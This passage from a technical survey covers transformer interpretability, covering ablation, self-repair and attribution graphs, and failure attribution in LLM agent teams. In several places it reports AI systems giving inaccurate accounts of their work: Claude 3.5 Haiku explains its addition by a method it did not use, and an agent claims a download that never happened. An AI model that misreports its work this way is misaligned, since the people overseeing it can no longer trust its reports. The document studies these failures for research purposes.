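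Wang and colleagues also introduced *path patching*, in which the replacement reaches only chosen later components, without passing through other heads. Working backwards from the answer with this method, they found three "name mover" heads that copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Four earlier heads made the name movers less likely to copy the repeated name, and others detected the repetition. The full map, or *circuit*, contained 26 heads. It resembles a support tree, except that the researchers had to find each link by experiment.

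### Why the replacement value matters

When an engineer removes a knowledge source from a blackboard system, it writes nothing, and the other modules can already handle that. A transformer has no equivalent of writing nothing, because every head writes a vector at every position, and even a vector of zeros is an input to the components that follow. Running a transformer "without" a head can therefore mean several things.

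| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the head wrote | Later components may never have received this input in training |
| The head's average over a set of texts | Whatever varies between those texts | The result depends on the choice of texts |
| The head's output on another text (resampling) | Whatever was specific to the original text | It brings in information from the other text, so results vary from one draw to the next |

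Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output as a constant. They instead replaced it with its average over sentences that had the same pattern, to preserve the grammar, but three different names. An average over sentences like the one about Mary would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because all of those sentences repeat a name.

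Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Their models judge whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer that differs in a single fact. Let a be a neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v gives a *dose* of

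λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is 2 × 4 / (6 − 2) = 2, which doubles the signal for "false". The same ablation therefore works against the right answer in one case and strengthens it in the other. A researcher who averaged the two results could conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

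### When removing the main heads changes little

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent. Using path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that now directly increased that lead. They called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while one tended to copy the subject of the sentence.

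The 26-head circuit included the backups but was still incomplete. It kept 87 percent of the model's lead when all other heads were replaced by their averages. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the leads of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart. The full model must have had other ways to reach the answer.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named baseball player plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

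Removing an attention layer that favoured the answer could make a later attention layer favour it more strongly. Some later MLPs that had been pushing against the answer also pushed less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 percent of the loss. The Chinchilla model showed this self-repair although it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads came from it.

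Removing whole layers from prompts of one kind is a drastic test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead and measured the results on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

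Some of this repair is a by-product of normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and normalisation then divides by a smaller length, which enlarges the remaining scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they consider the figure rough. Replacing one last-layer head's output with zeros could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been favouring that token. No later head or MLP could have caused this, because none received the head's output.

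Another part of the repair comes from neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution, as later heads did to L0H2 in GELU-4L. Without the head, they have less to erase, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but which neurons these were varied between prompts. For one head in the model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

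### Do components take over, or just stop resisting?

The word "repair" suggests that a component takes on new work after a loss. A neuron that merely erases less takes on nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair is of this kind. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. They then varied the dose to the core and measured how much 81 later components, such as single neurons, helped or hindered the correct verdict. A component that switches on only after a loss should stay level at first and then rise. A component that always responds to the core should follow a straight line:

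contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is its response to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component lowers the correct verdict's lead by 2 in the normal run, where λ is 1, and raises it by 1 when the core is neutral. Someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation would think the component had compensated for the ablation.

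Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative γ *counterweights* and the 16 with a positive γ *relays*. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

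This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in these tasks. It doesn't show that counterweights usually outnumber relays, because the researchers chose components whose outputs were visibly connected to words for truth or falsity. The main experiments also covered a one-word verdict, and longer answers may behave differently.

Components often oppose each other even when nobody removes anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

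Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied those backups using a test for components that seem unimportant until another one fails. They measured the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads, first from the intact model and then from a model without the three name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure fell to about 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

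The result can fit with the idea of a standing response, even though a dormant backup does nothing until it is needed. If own is 3 and γ is −3, a head contributes nothing in the normal run and 3 when the core is neutral. It would look dormant despite having responded all along.

### Are these heads like spare knowledge sources?

In Hearsay-II, either MOW or VERIFY could have supplied the word "by", so removing one of them would probably have changed nothing. The name movers and their backups are overdetermined in the same way. Gong and colleagues found that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head separately.

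The comparison fails when the apparent repair comes from normalisation or from a counterweight. VERIFY could do MOW's job because it could check the pronunciation of "by" and write the word. A counterweight that stops opposing "Mary" hasn't copied the name from anywhere, so an engineer who counted it as a spare name mover would overestimate how many parts of the model could copy the name.

An engineer could learn about the spare route in Hearsay-II by reading the code, because the designers wrote the rule that let VERIFY create a missing word. Researchers found the transformer's backup heads, which nobody wrote, by damaging the model. The method of Gong and colleagues still requires someone to know which heads to remove first.

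McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that produced the effect in the intact model or with the circuits that compensate for its loss. The blackboard distinction between authorship and dependence helps here. The original layer is the author of what it wrote, even if a substitute becomes active when that layer is ablated. The model's answer depends on the layer and its substitute as a group, because it may survive the loss of either one but not of both.

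### Attribution graphs

Patching can test only links that someone already suspects. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for mapping many of the steps behind a single prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

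The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Only a small fraction are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

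Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each position) and the normalisation at their values in the original run. The replacement then produces exactly the original output for that prompt.

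The *attribution graph* has four kinds of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections (called error nodes), and possible output tokens. The strength of a link is

link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph is too large to read, so a program keeps only the most influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. A researcher then groups similar features by hand.

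The resulting attribution graph supplies much of what the residual stream lacks. Unlike Hearsay-II's support links, its links have a size and a sign, so they can show that one feature suppressed another. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had links from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed.

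Lindsey and colleagues tested these links in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because the graph predicted the specific new answer, not just that the answer would get worse.

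### How far can the graph be trusted?

A replacement model can match the original model's output without reaching it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers, so short chains in a graph are easier to trust than long ones.

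Some of the tests were also weaker than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, in the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. For some links, the test could not have failed, because the procedure holds part of the model at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Error nodes cause a different problem because no links lead into them. In one example, a user asked for malicious code using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. An error node does at least mark where the explanation stops, whereas the erratic lines in SIAP's sonar data had looked like ordinary evidence.

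The graph also omits inactive features, much as Hearsay-II's support tree omitted rejected words. Lindsey and colleagues found that names familiar to the model suppress its features for declining to answer. If the model invents a fact about someone, part of the explanation may be that these features were off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

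Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training a transcoder can take a lot of compute. A researcher can build the graph from the model's own neurons instead, but they found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features. Shone and Dunlap's later results make using neurons more attractive.

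### A trace without the scheduler's reasons

Fixing the attention patterns makes the links add up, but it removes one of the main things to explain. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model drew on it because that word came after "Aunt" too.

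The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to features on the letter B and the text after it, but omitted the step that distinguished 1945 from the other two dates.

A blackboard trace without the scheduler's reasons has a similar gap. It shows that PROTEAN anchored helix 3 and which entries it used, but not why it did so at that point. A transformer's heads run in a fixed order, but the positions each head attends to depend on the text, so part of the question of control applies to transformers too. The comparison is loose, since a scheduler picks one action while a head can divide its attention among many positions.

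The tests have the same gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed when they changed features. They would therefore have missed any effect that worked by redirecting attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work.

### Explaining where a head looks

To decide how much to draw on an earlier token, a head computes a *query* vector from the stream at the current position and a *key* vector from the stream at the earlier one. Their dot product is the attention score. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features xᵢ and the stream at the earlier one is a sum of features yⱼ, then, leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, the score is

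score = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢᵀ W yⱼ

where W is a matrix from the head's learned weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, one useful pair would be "this word is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". Neither feature could produce the match without the other, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless explains attention patterns in terms of interacting features and adds the results to attribution graphs.

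Other researchers look for a few directions that account for most of a head's attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that are written at one token, read at another, and cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) breaks down query-key interactions to explain why a head attends to a particular token.

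A score also has to be compared with the other scores, because the head turns them all into shares that add up to 1. A high score for "Sally" means little if another word scores higher. The diagnosis module for the Vehicle Monitoring Testbed handled the same problem with ratings in a queue by comparing the delayed action with the one that had run. An explanation of why a head attended most to "Sally" should likewise include the other words with the highest scores.

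### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition shows why researchers can't just ask a model how it reached an answer. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" gave 95.

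Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum and how it had worked it out. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. When the researchers traced how the model arrived at its answer this time, they found the same set of features as before.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit of either number, the features for the approximate sum stayed mostly intact. This fits two parallel routes much better than the carrying method in the model's account, where the tens digit depends on the carried 1. The account is correct that the model handled the last digits separately, and carrying is a correct way to add.

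The model's explanation of how it adds is therefore plausible but not faithful, like a reconstructive explanation that isn't labelled as one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. Checking the arithmetic in the explanation would not reveal that the model used a different method, because every step is correct.

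The graph also simplifies the process. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

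## What does the shared record of an agent team show?

Agents in a team write to their shared record in sentences, and the scaffold can label each sentence with its author, so a person can read the record without the special methods needed to interpret a residual stream. Finding the step that went wrong is still hard, partly because the record is incomplete.

### A blackboard made of messages

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, revived the blackboard for language models. Their system, LbMAS, answers test questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each question, a language model generates one to three expert agents to work alongside the five agents used for every question.

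| Agent | What it writes |
|---|---|
| Planner | A plan, split into smaller tasks if the problem is complex |
| Critic | Any messages it considers wrong, with reasons |
| Conflict-resolver | The names of agents whose messages contradict each other |
| Cleaner | Any messages it considers useless or redundant, with reasons |
| Decider | The final answer, or a request to continue |

A control unit, which is also a language model, does the scheduler's job. In each round it reads the question and the blackboard and chooses which agents will act. Each chosen agent receives the whole blackboard in its prompt and adds a message. The run ends when the decider gives an answer. If the decider hasn't answered after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer and the program picks the one most similar to the others.

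The agents decide what to write in the public space, which all of them can read. The blackboard also has private spaces, where agents can discuss a contradiction found by the conflict-resolver. Each agent involved then writes a new public message. Someone reading only the public space would see that an agent had changed its answer, but not the argument that led to the change.

The invented experts' reply format has one field, for their output, and none for the messages they relied on. Every agent reads the entire blackboard, so knowing what an agent read doesn't much narrow down which messages it used. The critic and the conflict-resolver point to particular messages, so the record links objections to the messages they concern, but it has no links for support. The control unit is prompted only for the names of the agents it chooses, so its reasons aren't recorded. BB1's control blackboard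 held at least the preferences behind each choice.

The cleaner does the most damage to the record, because LbMAS deletes the messages the cleaner lists. An answer can then remain after the message it was based on is gone. Han and Zhang delete messages to save tokens and keep the discussion useful. When they instead marked messages as redundant and left them in place, accuracy fell slightly on all three sets of questions. It went from 85.17 to 84.38 percent on one (nine questions out of 1,140), from 54.04 to 53.53 percent on another (one out of 198) and from 72.6 to 71.0 percent on the third (eight out of 500).

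The benefit, if real, comes from shortening what the agents read, so the scaffold could move deleted messages and the cleaner's reasons to an archive that no agent sees. *AISAC* (2025) describes a scientific assistant that is modelled on systems like Hearsay-II and has a similar division. Its agents can change a shared blackboard, which records the author and time of every write, while a separate trace of the run is append-only.

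### A blackboard with more structure

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, give their agents much less freedom. The system writes programs for programming contests, and its blackboard has four parts:

- the problem, restated as input limits, goals, properties that every solution must have, and edge cases
- rival strategies, each with the conditions it needs, its estimated running time and its likely failures
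- tests, including inputs on which earlier programs failed
- possible repairs, each linked to the kind of failure it is meant to fix.

A developer could start from a repaired program, find the repair, follow its link to a failing input, and check that input against the limits in the problem. The blackboard also records which strategy an agent followed when it wrote a program, and Wei and colleagues say that one purpose of this record is attribution. The blackboard keeps rival strategies side by side, much like the alternatives in Hearsay-III's Choice Sets.

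A failing input is also better evidence than a critic's message, because anyone can run the program on it again.

ARIADNE still uses a pooled number to choose which draft to work on next. A draft's reward is 60 percent correctness, 20 percent speed and 20 percent code quality, and the search averages the rewards within each branch. Like RPOL's ratings, the average doesn't show what went into it, but ARIADNE keeps the test results beside it on the blackboard.

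This much structure suits contest problems, which have exact limits and outputs that a program can check. A team researching a question on the web has no equivalent test for most of what it writes.

### When the more confident entry wins

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives sample code for a simpler blackboard. Each entry has a value, an author, a time and a confidence, and the program stores it under a key that names the subject. A new entry replaces the old one under the same key if its confidence is equal or higher. If the writer gives no confidence, the program assumes 1.0, the top of the usual scale. An entry written without a confidence therefore replaces any less confident entry under the same key, and a less confident entry can't replace it.

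In an invented example, three agents look up the last bus home for a group of friends. The bus company has just changed its timetable, and the right answer is 21:40.

| Agent | Source | Value | Confidence | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Company website, partly loaded | 21:40 | 0.6 | Stores the entry |
| File agent | PDF timetable in the team's folder | 22:15 | 0.9 | Replaces the web agent's entry |
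| Map agent | Map service | 21:40 | 0.7 | Refuses the new entry |

The blackboard now holds one entry, a time of 22:15 that the file agent wrote with a confidence of 0.9. The scaffold copies the time into the itinerary, and the group misses the bus.

A developer who inspects the blackboard afterwards can't see that the agents disagreed, or that two of the three had the right time. The web agent's entry is gone, the map agent's entry never reached the blackboard, and the code doesn't record the refusal. Anything that reads the key gets even less information, because the read function returns the value without its author or confidence.

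The lost entries also affected how confident the team should have been. Suppose the three confidences are accurate, the sources are independent, and 21:40 and 22:15 are the only possible times and equally likely at the start. The two reports of 21:40 have odds of 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, which multiply to 3.5 to 1. The report of 22:15 has odds of 9 to 1. Together they favor 22:15 by 9 to 3.5, a probability of 72 percent. The wrong time would still have been the more likely answer, but 72 percent might have prompted someone to check.

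The author field is correct, but someone relying on it would make the wrong repair. The file agent copied the PDF accurately, and the fault was an old timetable in the folder. The entry has no source field, so a reader can't trace it to that PDF from the blackboard. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a visible trace can be used to distinguish a fault's origin from its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure. In the example, these are the old PDF, the file agent's reading of it, the entry 22:15, the itinerary and the missed bus, and the blackboard shows only the entry.

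### Keeping the losing entry

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists rollback and ways to explain conflicts among what shared workspaces for agents still need. Several designs from later that year keep more information about a disagreement than Roitman's sample code does.

When claims conflict, *LatticeMind* (2026) keeps the losing claim on record with the label "contested". If an agent writes a value that matches the current one, the program adds the new source to the existing entry. A developer can then see that the agents agreed and check whether they used the same source.

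*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores each claim on its recency, the software's rating of its evidence, and the agent's reliability on that subject. It ignores agents' self-reported confidence. If two claims' scores are too close, the existing claim stays in force and the program stores the new one as a pending conflict. But recency depends on when the agent made the claim, so information from an old timetable counts as new if an agent has just read it.

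*SEPM* (2026) uses confidence only to exclude evidence that scores below 0.70. It ranks evidence by type, from official records at the top to an agent's own inference at the bottom. When different sources at the highest available rank disagree, the system has to check again. If the PDF and the map service ranked equally, this rule would have handled the bus example best. The web agent's report would have fallen below the threshold, but the other two would have conflicted, so the system would have requested another check of the timetable.

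### Finding the fault by reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model can find the fault from a log that nobody has overwritten. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent teams, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

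For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They defined the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, although other researchers define it differently. The work took 84 hours, or a little under half an hour per log. Sometimes the experts had to visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether it had missed information or the information wasn't there. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations and discussed these until they agreed.

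The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the logs in three ways. In the *all-at-once* method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake. In *binary search*, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then kept halving that part in the same way until one step was left.

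The table gives average accuracy over four conditions: the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The study's two headline figures, 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step, therefore come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at naming the step. Combining the two methods, by choosing the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.9 to 12.3 percent but used 70 percent more tokens than the step-by-step method. On the longest logs, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero.

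Identifying the agent responsible for a failure can do little to locate the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent. If a browsing agent acted 40 times, someone who knows only that it was at fault still has 40 steps to check.

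Step accuracy can also overstate how well a method works, because decisive steps may cluster in certain positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes scoring three rules that ignore the text and always choose the first, middle or last step, then crediting a method only for how much it beats the best of these.

Who&When's results were more useful when combined across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. A developer with many failed runs could learn which agent to improve first, even though most verdicts on individual steps were wrong.

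### What fuller traces changed

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents produced, but not everything they received. If an agent ignores a date that the user specified, it may have overlooked the date, or the scaffold may have cut the date from its prompt. A log of outputs may look the same in both cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

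Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, from the algorithm that assembled most of the Who&When teams, and from a single-agent programming system whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Software between each system and its language model saved every request and response. Each step in the trace has the agent's full input, its output and any record of the tools it used. The trace also describes the system's setup, including its agents, their instructions and its code.

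To measure the value of this information, the researchers had a language-model agent search each trace for the fault, then removed parts of the trace and repeated the test.

| What the trace contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76 percent improvement in step accuracy, relative to the lower figure. In absolute terms, the full trace led to the right step in about 30 more of the 220 runs. This is strong evidence that the missing inputs mattered, since the runs and the searching agent were the same each time.

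Even with the full trace, the wrong step was identified in 70 percent of runs. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8 percent for decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52 percent for those in the last third. An early planning error may look reasonable until something that depends on it fails.

Some of the remaining error may be in the answer key. Agreement between the annotators' first independent judgements was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

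### Scores in late 2026

Step accuracy on Who&When has since reached at least 50 percent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like. From a failed run, it selects the most unusual 20 percent of steps, adds the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, and passes only these to a language-model judge. With one existing judging method, this raised step accuracy from 41.9 to 50.0 percent and agent accuracy from 62.5 to 72.3 percent. On the longer Magentic-One logs, step accuracy was only 31.0 percent.

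*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations as it reads the log, instead of its written verdict. They report the best step accuracy among the methods they compared on four datasets, including Who&When and TraceElephant. Their lead over the next-best method was 5.7 percentage points on the algorithm-built teams in Who&When and 9.2 points on Magentic-One.

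*BLADE* (2026), which audits how agents use information, reports averages of 57.6 percent for the step and 66.8 percent for the agent over five sets of runs. Reading the whole log at once averaged 52.0 percent for the step on the same sets, so the auditing added 5.6 points. Researchers inserted faults into some of the runs, which makes the figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

Failures are still harder to trace in long runs, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) provides 1,140 failed long runs for comparing methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still markedly less accurate at identifying the step responsible for a failure than the agent responsible.

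### What an author tag leaves open

An author tag identifies who made a contribution, which was sometimes hard to determine in Hearsay-II. But "author" can mean several things in an agent team, including the agent's role and the language model behind it. LbMAS picks each new agent's model at random from two, so a message signed "planner" could come from either. On one set of mathematics problems, the system scored 78.6 percent when every agent used one model and 58.4 percent when every agent used the other. A developer who knew only the role might rewrite the planner's instructions when the model was the problem.

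The tag also attributes to the agent the effects of anything the scaffold did to its input. If the scaffold shortened the conversation and dropped a warning, and the agent then made the mistake the warning was about, the tag still lists the agent as the author.

A deeper limit is that a message is the agent's own account of its work. When Hearsay-II's word module wrote "by" on the blackboard, the entry was the result of its work. When an agent writes "I checked all five files and found no errors", the entry is a claim about work that happened elsewhere. The claim may be false, as when Magentic-One's coordinating agent reported a download that had never happened. (An agent's private reasoning raises the same difficulty as the private data inside a knowledge source.)

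An agent's report can also mislead by leaving out an obstacle to its work. Suppose one agent can't open the file of last year's prices and writes a summary based on this year's alone, without mentioning the problem. A second agent assumes the summary is complete and concludes that prices are stable. The second agent wrote the wrong conclusion, but a link back to the summary would lead to a message in which every sentence is true. The failed attempt to open the file would appear only in the record of tool use. A developer therefore needs that record as well as the messages, and the scaffold should write it automatically.

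Another remedy comes from HASP/SIAP, the sonar program, which listed expected evidence that had not been found. A scaffold could similarly list the files and websites that a task requires, and compare the list with the record of tool use before accepting a report. This would catch the missing price file, but not an obstacle that nobody had thought to list.

### Which links can a scaffold record?

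HASP/SIAP recorded every change along with whatever made it, and agent teams can easily do the same. The scaffold carries the agents' messages, so it can save each message, each refused entry and each old value without the agents' cooperation. Roitman's guide also includes a trace-event format that would fill most of the gaps in its own blackboard. Each event includes an agent's name, input, output and tool calls, as well as the event that triggered it.

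The link to the triggering event is useful, but it isn't a support link. In the bus example, the same request to find the last bus might trigger all three agents, and a link to that request wouldn't lead to the PDF. Hearsay-II's support links differed from its triggers in the same way.

Support links transfer only in part. A scaffold can record everything an agent received, and any evidence from earlier messages must be somewhere in that input. But in a system like LbMAS, that means linking to every message on the blackboard. Asking agents to cite the messages they used would give a shorter list, but it would be another self-report. HASP/SIAP's knowledge sources created links as part of the inference, whereas a language model can cite one message and rely on another. Citations are still worth collecting as a guide to where to look first, as long as nobody treats them as proof.

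The old complaint that a full trace is too long to be an explanation also applies here. TraceElephant's results favor recording more, while DuoTrace improved accuracy by showing the judge less. A scaffold can do both if it saves everything and a separate program selects what to show, as Pavlin and Corkill proposed in 1984. DuoTrace's selection can still miss a decisive step that doesn't look unusual. For example, when the file agent read the old timetable, that step would have looked like any other successful file read.

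## Can rerunning an agent team identify the responsible step?

A developer can test a suspected step in a failed run by rerunning the team from partway through with one message changed. This applies the idea behind ablation to a single act instead of a whole module. The developer first has to choose a definition of the decisive step, because researchers use two, and the choice can change which agent is held responsible.

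### Earliest correction or point of no return?

Who&When (Zhang et al.) looks for the *earliest correction*, the first mistake that could have been fixed to save the run, while TraceElephant (Chen et al.) looks for the *point of no return*, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

In an invented example, four agents order lunch for a conference where 14 guests want vegan meals. The ordering agent always orders what the checker approves.

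| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step have saved the run? | Could the run still have succeeded afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | Misread the guest list and wrote "4 vegan meals" | Yes | Yes, if the planner or checker had read the list |
| 2 | Planner | Put 4 vegan meals in the order | Yes | Yes, if the checker had read the list |
| 3 | Checker | Approved the order without opening the list | Yes | No |
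| 4 | Ordering agent | Placed an order that nobody can change | Yes | No |

The records agent is responsible if we go by the earliest correction, which is at step 1, but the checker is responsible if we go by the point of no return, which is step 3.

The earliest correction is more useful for repair, because it identifies a change that would have worked before any other agent built on the mistake. For assigning blame, the point of no return is a better fit because it reflects whose job it was to stop the error. Chen and colleagues say that if a verifier should have caught something an earlier agent made up and didn't, the failure belongs to the verifier. But that places no blame on the records agent, and most people assigning blame would want to mention both. A developer who wants to improve the team, and not just this run, might also start with the checker, since a better checker would catch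 other agents' mistakes too.

The point of no return also depends on the rest of the team. If the developer added a second checker after the first, the point of no return would move to the second, even though the first checker's behavior hadn't changed.

Either definition can be hard to apply to a real log. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. Nine of those 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In seven, they found no clear error at the step the annotators had marked. This uncertainty is a good reason to test a suspected step by changing it.

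### Replaying a run with one change

To test step 1 of the lunch order, a developer would do the following:

1. During the original run, save every request to a language model or tool, along with the reply.
2. Restart the team. Whenever an agent makes a request that comes before the chosen step, check that it matches the saved one and return the saved reply.
3. At the chosen step, replace "4 vegan meals" with "14 vegan meals".
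4. Let the agents continue with live models and tools.
5. Compare the outcome with that of runs continued from the same point with the original message.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replays agent teams this way. It stops if a request doesn't match the recorded one, so the agents reach the chosen step with the same history as before.

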